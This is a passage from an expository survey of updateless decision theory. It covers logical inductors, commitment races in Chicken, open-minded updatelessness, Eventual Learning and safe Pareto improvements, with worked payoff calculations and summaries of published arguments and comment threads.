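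In case 2, the agent can trace the predictor's entire search. If the forecast were one-boxing, the agent would prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and would take both. If the forecast were two-boxing, it would prove that taking both pays $1,000, find nothing better, and again take both. All this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

A commenter pointed out that the case 2 agent's behavior is partly excusable, because the agent cannot prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would pay nothing and never proves that it would pay $1,000,000.

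This is a better argument than the logical mugging for sometimes ignoring one's own calculations. Demski gives it as an example of an all-upside case, in which the agent that keeps to the earlier policy is itself richer. It won't persuade a two-boxer, who would take both boxes without simulating anything. But it gives someone who already takes one box in Newcomb's problem a reason to keep doing so when they have a faster computer.

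### Choosing early and thinking later

To ignore the result of a calculation sensibly, an agent needs probabilities from before it did the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave the first detailed part of an answer, an algorithm called the *logical inductor*. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long computations and about its own probabilities, and refines these probabilities over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A statement's ticket pays $1 if the statement is true, and the prices must be such that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If even digits kept turning up half the time and the price of "even" stayed at $0.80, a trader could profit by selling, so the price has to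 fall. The inductor therefore learns patterns among mathematical facts, often before it can prove the individual cases.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses an inductor in two stages. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer, and the policy determines how the agent uses what it learns. In agent simulates predictor, this works if the first stage is short enough for the predictor to reproduce. The predictor then responds to the policy, and the agent does best by choosing a policy of predictably taking one box. In the logical mugging, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to compute in the first stage.

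The post calls this a "dirty trick" because the results depend on when the first stage ends, and it offers no principled way to choose that time. If the stage ends too late, the inductor has already learned the digit, and if it ends too early, the probabilities are unreliable and the agent may choose a foolish policy. An agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to compute has to choose its policy while it still takes very strange possibilities seriously.

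Changing the moment doesn't appear to help with the Troll Bridge problem. The agent occasionally tries a random action to learn its effect. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, but not if the agent crosses deliberately. According to the post's proof sketch, the agent eventually uses Löb's theorem to conclude that crossing is a bad idea, much as the agent in the $5 and $10 problem reasoned its way to taking the $5. From then on it crosses only as an experiment, so the bridge blows up every time it crosses.

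*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* instead uses a universal inductor, which starts without any theorems and so is uncertain which mathematical theory it is in. An agent can choose its policy while the inductor is still uncertain. The attempt failed because the logical mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation will return, which is different from uncertainty about which axioms hold.

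### Learning against strategic advantage

Martín Soto, who had worked on updatelessness about logic with Demski, argued in February 2024 that no clever design will remove this difficulty. Knowing a digit of pi can help an agent in many situations, including some it cannot foresee. But if the agent lets its choices depend on the digit, it may lose the benefits of following one policy whether the digit is odd or even. Soto thinks this trade-off applies to every piece of information an agent could learn.

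An agent could learn everything and then decide which information to use, but it would need a rule for deciding. If the rule depends on the information, a predictor can anticipate how the agent will respond to it, and the agent has already lost the advantage. Otherwise, the agent chose the rule without using that information, and the rule may turn out to be a bad one.

Soto acknowledges that the trade-off disappears when an agent knows which situations it will face. If the digit's only use is to answer a quiz-show question, the agent can plan to compute it on the show and then forget it. If the only danger is one particular mugging, the agent can commit to paying in that mugging and use the digit freely everywhere else. In practice, agents rarely know in advance how a fact will matter or even which facts they might learn.

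Whether a fact is safe to use can also depend on the predictor. Suppose a predictor pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 had the bit been 0. The agent can first look at a clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit 75% of the time. Always paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. If the predictor keeps the clue as it is when it works out what the agent would have done, the agent does better by paying only when the clue is 1:

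½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) + ½ × $0 = $0.625.

If the predictor instead always imagines the agent seeing a clue of 0, the same policy never wins the prize. It costs $1 whenever the clue is 1 and the bit is 0, which happens one time in eight, so its expected value is −$0.125. The agent should therefore decide how to respond to the clue before looking at it, and it needs to know something about the predictor to decide well.

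Soto and Demski tried building logical inductors into an updateless theory so that the agent's mathematical knowledge would grow over time. They had some ideas for reconciling learning with strategic advantage, but according to Soto, the work only made the trade-off between the two look more fundamental, and it left a free parameter, namely what to update on. Functional decision theory doesn't face that question because someone has to give its agent fixed beliefs about which computations affect which.

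Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise this picture of updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted, unless another agent would harm its own interests to punish it for knowing something. The "agent simulates predictor" problem supports his view. The predictor leaves the box empty because the agent takes both boxes, and an agent that simulated the predictor and still took one box would get the million.

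Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said that the picture of an agent afraid of information was partly a caricature for illustration. But the earlier self has to judge which future choices should depend on which future discoveries, and it may judge badly. The right rule depends on what the agent believes, so agents with different priors will choose different rules, and these may work badly together. Soto doubted that greater intelligence alone would fix this. More intelligent agents can find better ways to cooperate, but they can also find better ways to exploit each other, just as a Go program that easily beats humans does not easily beat a copy of itself.

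Yudkowsky's answer works when the agent can list its possible discoveries beforehand and say how it would want to respond to each, as it can with a digit of pi. It cannot do this for a mathematical idea it has not thought of yet. Working out a good response to every possible discovery would also take a lot of thought, and the agent would be learning while doing it.

Demski and two co-authors ran into a related limit in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if only its outward behaviour affects its payoff, because any policy that involves self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole policy in one enormous calculation. A realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation, so its earlier self must be able to trust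 it without predicting exactly what it will do. They prove a similar theorem for UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time, but only by assuming that the agent's separate choices never work against each other. Both theorems use one fixed set of probabilities, so they don't cover an agent whose prior changes as it thinks. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) questions the goal itself, treating UDT as an extreme case in which the demand for consistency can conflict with learning.

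### Updating on computations but not on observations

In the discussion of Soto's argument, one commenter proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on everything it computes but not on what it observes. This agent pays in the ordinary mugging, because it learns the result of the coin flip by observation, and it never has a reason to stop thinking. It also doesn't have to keep a prior under which 2 + 2 might be 5.

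The agent refuses to pay in the logical mugging once it has computed the digit. It presumably also takes both boxes in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, since it learns the forecast by computing it. Before doing either calculation, it would prefer to bind itself to act differently, so it isn't reflectively consistent. The commenter accepted this because logical muggings are probably rare and an agent that saw one coming could commit in advance, for example by building another agent to handle it. Soto replied that the agent would have to make such commitments before it had thought much about them, which was the original problem. Other agents might also decline to adopt the compromise if they expected to gain by committing before doing the calculations.

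The compromise also depends on a clear line between computing and observing. Soto doubted that there is one, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that no sharp boundary separates truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. The commenter thought the line was clear in an agent's design, because engineers can specify which channel brings in observations and count everything the agent calculates internally as computation.

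Nesov's thought experiment *counterfactual calculation* shows how much can depend on where the line is drawn. A test asks whether the value of a long formula is even or odd, and beforehand each is equally likely. The agent uses a calculator that is right 99% of the time, sees "even", and writes that down. A predictor then describes the counterfactual case in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula, and offers to write whatever answer the agent chooses on the test sheet in that case.

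An agent that updates is 99% sure that the value is even. Because the formula is the same in both cases, it concludes that the calculator in the other case has probably made a mistake and asks for "even". Under the prior, however, a policy of always writing "even" is right only half the time, while writing what the calculator shows is right 99% of the time. An updateless agent therefore asks for "odd". Several commenters added that the answer depends on how the other case comes about. For example, if the predictor merely changed the display, the agent should ask for "even".

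Under the compromise, the agent asks for "odd" if reading a calculator counts as observation. If it had worked out the value in its head with the same reliability, it would ask for "even". But a brain is also a fallible calculator, as one commenter remarked, and an engineer could put the same calculator chip inside an AI or on the desk beside it. Drescher made much the same point against TDT, using the example of a theorem prover that shows its results on a screen. Engineers can decide what counts as part of the agent, but then moving a chip from the desk into the machine changes the agent's answer, even though the chip is equally reliable in both places.

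## Commitment races and commitments that can be revised

In most of the problems so far, one agent chooses a policy and a predictor responds to it. When two agents can predict each other, each wants the other to be the one that responds. An agent can try to arrange this by committing before it learns what the other will do, but if both do so, they may be bound to policies that clash.

### Chicken

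In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or drive straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row driver's payoff first:

| | Other yields | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drive straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, has committed to driving straight. A *responder* is a driver who waits to see whether the other has committed, and then yields, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. Two responders both yield. Each driver has to decide whether to commit or to be a responder before seeing what the other has done. If a driver thinks the other is a responder with probability p, then

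- committing is worth p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10
- waiting and responding is worth p × 0 − (1 − p) × 1

Committing is better than waiting when the probability p that the other driver is a responder is above 0.9. At p = 0.95, committing is worth 0.45 and waiting is worth −0.05. But if each driver believes that the other is a responder with probability 0.95, both commit and each loses 10.

Each driver has calculated correctly from a false belief. If they knew that they had the same beliefs and payoffs, each could work out that the other would commit too. In a large population where drivers meet at random, a driver does better by committing only while fewer than one in ten commit. When exactly one in ten commits, committers and responders both have an average payoff of −0.1.

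*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general pattern among agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and also "cowards", because they give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. Whichever agent commits first can largely control what the others do. They would all benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

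Even commitments that aren't aggressive can be dangerous. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that commit to punishing bullying but differ slightly on what counts as bullying. Suppose two heirs must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and the younger has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each heir the same fraction of the most they could get, or $66.67 for the elder and $33.33 for the younger. If each heir has committed to the rule that favours them, their demands add up to $116.67, and each must punish the other's demand as bullying.

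Which agent commits "first" in these races depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. An agent can learn a great deal about its rival just by thinking. If it works out in advance what the rival will do, it is in effect like a driver in a game of Chicken who has already seen the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window. It therefore has a reason to commit before it thinks about the rival in any detail.

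One objection is that intelligent agents would see the crash coming. Kokotajlo replies that they would weigh the value of further thought against the pressure to commit, and that the pressure makes them commit too early, when they know less than they later will. Humans are partly protected because they find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program can alter its own code. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when first hearing of the idea, and was later glad that this had not been binding. But Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem in practice.

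### Two updateless agents

Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. An updateless agent has an advantage over an updating agent that can predict it. In a game of Chicken, if the updateless agent's policy is to drive straight whatever happens, the updating agent's best option is to yield.

Demski (2019) argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that an updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game, since one of the things it can decide early is to decide later. When two such agents meet, they cannot both have this option. Each wants to choose the best policy for dealing with the other, but must examine the other without updating on what it finds. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents are choosing whole policies, which is harder than choosing single acts, and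 they have less time to think.

Updating agents also have to guess what others will do, but they can draw on experience of similar encounters. An updateless agent chooses as if it lacked that experience. This works well when the agent coordinates with its own copies, as in the two-copies problem, because they share a prior and a list of policies. Two agents with separate origins don't share these. People usually have similar expectations because they have learned similar things from living in the same world, so an agent that goes back to its prior loses much of what it has in common with others.

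In the discussion of Demski's post, one commenter suggested that an updateless agent could yield to a driver who had always been mad but crash into one who had become mad to exploit it, so clever rivals would have no reason to go mad. Another commenter replied that the agent would have to keep to this plan even after proving that its rival would not yield, and that nobody knows how to build such an agent in general.

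An updateless agent can wait and respond instead of driving straight, and this is its best policy if its prior gives a probability above one tenth to meeting a committed rival. But the agent then depends heavily on that prior being right. Martín Soto compares strong updatelessness to a very risky bet. In Chicken, a responder never loses more than 1, while a committed driver can lose 10. Soto suggests that updating agents might therefore survive longer, just as gamblers who limit their stakes often outlast those who always maximise their expected winnings. But agents that always respond may gradually lose most of what they have to agents that exploit them.

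### Defectors among cooperators

An agent can benefit from fixed behavior without having made a commitment. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai describes a population of mostly timeless or updateless agents and a few CDT agents. No agent can tell which kind another is. They meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the CDT agents do better.

Suppose each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator 0. Let c be the share of CDT agents, who always defect. The updateless agents all reason alike, so they will either all cooperate or all defect:

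- If they cooperate, each expects (1 − c) × 5.
- If they defect, each gets 1.

Cooperating is better for them as long as c is below 80%. A CDT agent then expects (1 − c) × 6 + c × 1, or 6 − 5c, which is always 1 more than an updateless agent expects.

| Share of CDT agents | Each updateless agent expects | Each CDT agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95 | 5.95 |
| 10% | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.50 |
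| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An updateless agent cannot collect the extra point by defecting, because the others who reason as it does would defect too and they would all get 1, so by its own calculation it isn't making a mistake. The CDT agents reason no better, but they gain because they are few, the cooperators cannot identify them, and their choices don't affect whether the cooperators cooperate. If all agents could identify each other's type, the updateless agents would defect only against CDT agents. With CDT agents at 10% of the population, the updateless agents would then average 4.60 and the CDT agents would get 1.

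Someone who has not yet decided what kind of agent to be would earn more by joining the defectors, if their decision has no link to what the existing cooperators do. If newcomers keep copying whoever earns more, the share of CDT agents, c, rises and the population's average payoff, 5 − 4c, falls. Once the share passes 80%, the remaining updateless agents defect as well and everybody gets 1. So a population of updateless agents can be much better off than a population of CDT agents and still lose ground to CDT agents. Updateless agents therefore have a strong reason to find out whom they are dealing with.

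### When an agent thinks of something new

An early commitment can also fail because the agent had not thought of something important. Someone may discover halfway through a board game that it has a rule they had never considered, so they had not even been uncertain about it. Philosophers call such a discovery *awareness growth*.

Updating does not cover these cases, because it redistributes probability among possibilities that already had some. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, imagines someone who sorts people into liberals, centrists and conservatives and assigns a probability to their friend Jan being each of these. If they learn that Jan is not a conservative, they can update in the usual way. But if they merely acquire the concept of a leftist, the rule for updating does not determine how likely it is that Jan is one, because they had no prior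 probability for that possibility.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility it hadn't considered. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. That may be impossible, for example if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the move it had planned. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior it should have started with, had it known of the new possibility. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

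Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor forecasts her whole policy perfectly and moves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing hers. A normal predictor drives straight if it forecasts that she would yield to it, and yields if it forecasts that she would drive straight regardless. With the payoffs above, always driving straight earns her 1, and yielding whenever the predictor drives straight earns her −1.

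There may also be "crazy" predictors, which drive straight whatever Alice's policy is. They need not be irrational. Such a predictor might have committed itself on the basis of some idea of fairness that Alice has never considered. If the probability of a crazy predictor is c, always driving straight is worth (1 − c) × 1 − c × 10, or 1 − 11c, and yielding is worth −1. Yielding is the better policy when c is above 2/11, or about 18%. (Macé and colleagues give a win a value of 0 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold to 10%.)

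Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always driving straight, confident that the predictor will yield, and then sees it drive straight at her. It then occurs to her that the predictor might be crazy. If she decides that she should have given the two types equal probabilities, her old policy was worth −4.5 and yielding was worth −1, so she yields.

Rebuilding the prior differs from updating on what she has seen. If Alice decided that the right prior for crazy predictors was 5%, driving straight would have been worth 0.45, so she would keep to her policy and crash. An agent that updated would give way regardless of the prior, because a normal predictor that had correctly forecast a policy of always driving straight would not be coming towards her.

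### How a predictor can exploit an open mind

A normal predictor can foresee that if it drives straight, Alice will think of crazy predictors, rebuild her prior and yield. So it drives straight and she gets −1, though it would have yielded to a closed-minded Alice.

Macé and colleagues therefore consider a second open-minded version, which revises its policy after a discovery only if this would not let another agent exploit it. When the rebuilt prior gives the two types equal probabilities, the three versions do as follows:

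| Version | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Value by the rebuilt prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Open-minded, follows the best policy | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, but never exploitable | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |

The version that refuses to be exploited acts just like the closed-minded one here. The two would differ when nobody stood to gain from the discovery, such as when the agent finds out about a forgotten rule in a game of patience. No version can always follow the best policy according to the rebuilt prior and also always avoid exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer to follow the best policy and accept occasional exploitation, because an agent that endorses its rebuilt prior has no reason to crash into crazy predictors just to stop normal ones from winning.

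Their answer depends on there being a prior that Alice *should* have had. One popular rule for adding a new possibility is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Pettigrew rejects this rule with a version of Jan's case. Someone who knows nothing about Jan assigns a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative, then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. They might reasonably now assign one quarter to each of the four positions, since they would have done so had they known of all four from the start. This makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative", although the two were equally likely before.

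An open-minded agent needs the kind of reasoning in that example, but the result depends heavily on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If Alice thinks of two kinds of crazy predictor and spreads her probabilities evenly over all three types, the chance of a crazy one rises from one half to two thirds. Pettigrew applied several standard arguments for updating to awareness growth and found that they supported different rules, some too weak and others too strong. He concluded that reason constrains responses to new possibilities much less than responses to new evidence. Two sensible Alices could therefore settle on 10% and 30%, and one of them would yield while the other crashed.

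### Can a revocable commitment deter anyone?

A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that the point of a commitment in Chicken is that it cannot be taken back. If the other driver knows that Alice might change her mind, they have less reason to yield. The commenter thought Alice should decide whether to commit based on her best estimate of how many opponents are crazy. She could also assign some probability to all her specific hypotheses being wrong.

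One of the co-authors agreed that Alice should allow for this and that it could prevent some bad commitments. But allowing for it does not settle what she should do once she has thought of a particular new hypothesis. She can go on judging her commitment from the point of view of someone who had never heard of crazy predictors, or she can judge it by the prior she now thinks she should have had. The co-author argued that she gives up no expected value by choosing the second, because yielding is the better policy under that prior. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, though it means that her threats will deter fewer opponents.

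Kokotajlo also worried, in the same discussion, that the race would continue in another form. Agents could act crazily on purpose to make others aware of crazy strategies, so that they rebuilt their priors and gave in. Everyone would then race to change the others' priors first. The reply was that an agent who gives in this way is no worse off than one who had known of all the possibilities from the start. An Alice who had always given crazy predictors a probability of one half would also yield, and normal predictors would take advantage of her in the same way. On this view, open-mindedness only gives other agents an incentive to tell her things she would have wanted to know.

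That reply works best if the agent has firm principles for setting its priors. If it doesn't, a rival can choose which possibilities to bring to its attention, and in what order, to push the rebuilt prior in a direction that suits the rival. Pettigrew's results suggest that such principles will be hard to find. Still, open-mindedness removes one cause of hasty commitments, because an agent that expects to judge its policies by a better-informed prior later on need not fear that thinking more will destroy the benefits of being updateless.

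Kokotajlo also doubted that the remedy extends to logical facts. Suppose Alice becomes aware of a mathematical statement and learns its proof at the same moment. Under the open-minded rule, she should act on the probability she should have given the statement before she saw the proof, but nobody knows how to determine that probability. The co-author accepted this and replied that every theory relying on priors over logical facts has the same problem.

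Macé and colleagues do not settle whether an open-minded agent would want to stay open-minded. It might prefer to close its mind to save computing time, or because it expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. It might also close its mind because others treat closed-minded agents differently. For example, a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective threat. Agents that closed their minds for this last reason would restart the commitment race.

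### One coin toss, every week

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) supports revising priors because an agent with a fixed prior may never learn what problem it faces, a concern that has nothing to do with rivals. Demski starts with the mugger who returns every week over the same coin toss. An updateless agent never stops paying. Had the coin landed the other way, this mugger would have paid $10,000 in each week in which it forecast a payment, so the choice between always paying and never paying is a larger version of the original choice.

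Demski expects many people who would pay in the first week to feel foolish by the hundredth, when they have given up $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. The feeling may be stronger if the predictor uses a digit of pi. But several commenters were content to keep paying, and one noted that the case resembles a single mugging paid in instalments. So repetition alone is a weak argument against someone who understood the first deal when they accepted it.

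Demski's better argument is about where the prior comes from. People who say that UDT pays the mugger usually assume that its prior matches the description of the problem. A real agent would have to learn that it was in such a problem. It needs a broad prior to learn much about the world, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange possibilities. In one of these, the agent wakes up in Lizard World, whose inhabitants admire updating and reward anyone who would have refused to pay muggers on Earth.

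Suppose the prior gives Earth and Lizard World a probability of one half each, and the mugger is on Earth. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards give. If they give more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay on Earth, even after a lifetime of evidence that it lives there. An agent that updated would soon have stopped taking the lizards into account. The anti-muggers described earlier have the same effect, but Demski argues that a broad prior will contain a great many such worlds.

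A commenter answered that there might be as many worlds that punish updating as worlds that reward it, so their effects would cancel out. Demski doubted that everything would cancel, but agreed that the post had overstated the problem. The revised claim was that an updateless agent with a broad prior will *often* respond more to imaginary worlds than to what it knows about its own, unless someone has designed the prior to prevent this.

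Demski suggests a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent always applies UDT with the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward without limit. For example, an agent might always use the beliefs it held at half its present age. If it saw the result of the toss at the age of 20, it would keep paying until it was 40 and then stop. By then it would also have stopped refusing because of the lizards, if it knew by the age of 20 that it lived on Earth. It could still pay muggers who tossed new coins, because it would not yet have taken those results into account.

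The obvious objection is that the agent is no longer dynamically consistent. Before the toss, it would want its later self to keep paying after 40, and would rewrite itself if it could. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection and add that UDT departs from the best play in the actual world only when it has a good reason. Demski replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. An agent with a poor prior might also rewrite itself badly. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that an updateless agent would keep its own procedure. Theorems that Demski and two co-authors proved in 2025 partly fill this gap, but they assume one fixed set of probabilities, which is the assumption in dispute here.

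The critic also says that an agent must trust its prior. Demski replies that people often trust beliefs they do not yet hold, such as those of a better-informed friend or their future selves. Similarly, an agent may be unsure which prior it should have, and while it is still finding out, it should update on the answer. Demski does not claim to know exactly when an agent should update, and offers Eventual Learning mainly to show the conflict between UDT and learning.

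Another of Demski's suggestions is to treat the branches as parties to a negotiation. Suppose the predictor will come five times, the agent starts with $500 in either branch, and the branches agree on the policy that maximises the product of their final wealth:

| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the rewarded branch | Wealth in the mugged branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
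| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, whereas an agent that maximised its average wealth would pay all five times. Demski admits that the analysis is rough, not least because the agent in the mugged branch gains nothing from the deal and so has no reason to negotiate. It also isn't clear that the bargaining is what makes the agent stop. Maximising the product gives the same answer as maximising the average *logarithm* of wealth with equal weight on each branch. An ordinary updateless agent would therefore also stop after two payments if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth, so that each extra dollar mattered less as it grew richer.

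### More than one way to be partly updateless

Eventual Learning is one compromise between updating on everything and updating on nothing. Soto points out that such compromises do not lie on a single scale from less to more updateless. They form a *lattice*, a structure in which some pairs of items have no order between them. Two facts are enough to show this, the result of a coin toss and a digit of pi. Suppose an agent has learned both, and that both are unfavourable. A mugger then asks for money on the basis of each:

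| The agent updates on | Coin mugging | Digit mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Pays | Pays |
| The digit only | Pays | Refuses |
| The coin only | Refuses | Pays |
| Both | Refuses | Refuses |

The agent in the top row is the most updateless, and the one in the bottom row is the least. Neither of the two agents in the middle is more updateless than the other, because each updates on a fact that the other ignores. With ten facts there would be 1,024 such agents, and more if they could also choose *when* to update on each fact.

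Advice to be "a bit more updateless" does not specify which facts to ignore, so two agents in a commitment race could both follow it and still disagree about what counts as a fair starting point for a bargain. Soto thinks it unlikely that advanced AI systems would all settle on the same precisely specified compromise, because each would have to judge which facts were safe to learn using what it already believed about game theory and the other agents. Soto also reads open-minded updatelessness more modestly than its inventors do, as a way to look for partial commitments that seem likely to help. On this reading, it does not remove the conflict between learning and strategic advantage.

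### Commitments that limit the damage

Some recent proposals allow that commitments will sometimes clash and try to limit the damage. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) considers two agents that each commit to a share of a pie before looking at what the other has done. If both demand 51%, each lets the other keep up to 49% instead of destroying everything, then destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Under the same rule, they would each keep 35% if both demanded 55%, and 20% if both demanded 60%.

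The extra half point is meant to discourage greed. Suppose one agent demands 70% and the other 51%. If each agent only reduced the other's share to what its own demand left over, the greedy agent would keep 49%, as much as it could have got with a modest demand, and it would sometimes meet an agent that gives in and keep 70%. With the extra punishment it keeps only 28%. But its rival keeps only 9%, so under this rule an agent still loses a lot when it meets a very greedy one.

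Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw in the larger argument. An agent could add an exception to its rule and yield to any rival that had locked in an extreme demand without foreseeing the exception. The exception would save the agent from some damaging fights, and by definition it could not encourage anyone who knew about it. But if agents adopt such exceptions, blindly locking in an extreme demand becomes worthwhile after all, and the race may start again. The author still thinks graded punishment can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

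Another approach is to look for a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they were going to use. In Chicken, for example, the drivers could fit bumpers that reduce the loss from a crash from 10 to 2, and bind themselves to drive as if the loss were still 10. They would then crash as often as before but lose less in each crash. They would not have to agree on who ought to yield.

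The promise to drive as before is essential, because if the drivers took the bumpers into account, committing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting a responder was above 0.5 instead of 0.9. Two drivers who put that chance at 0.6 would have yielded to each other without bumpers, but with them would both commit and lose 2 each. Others must therefore be able to check that the drivers kept their promise, perhaps only afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements that rely on commitments of this kind. It gives efficient methods for deciding whether an improvement exists in some cases and proves that the question is computationally hard in others, so even agents willing to adopt a safe improvement may not be able to find one in time.
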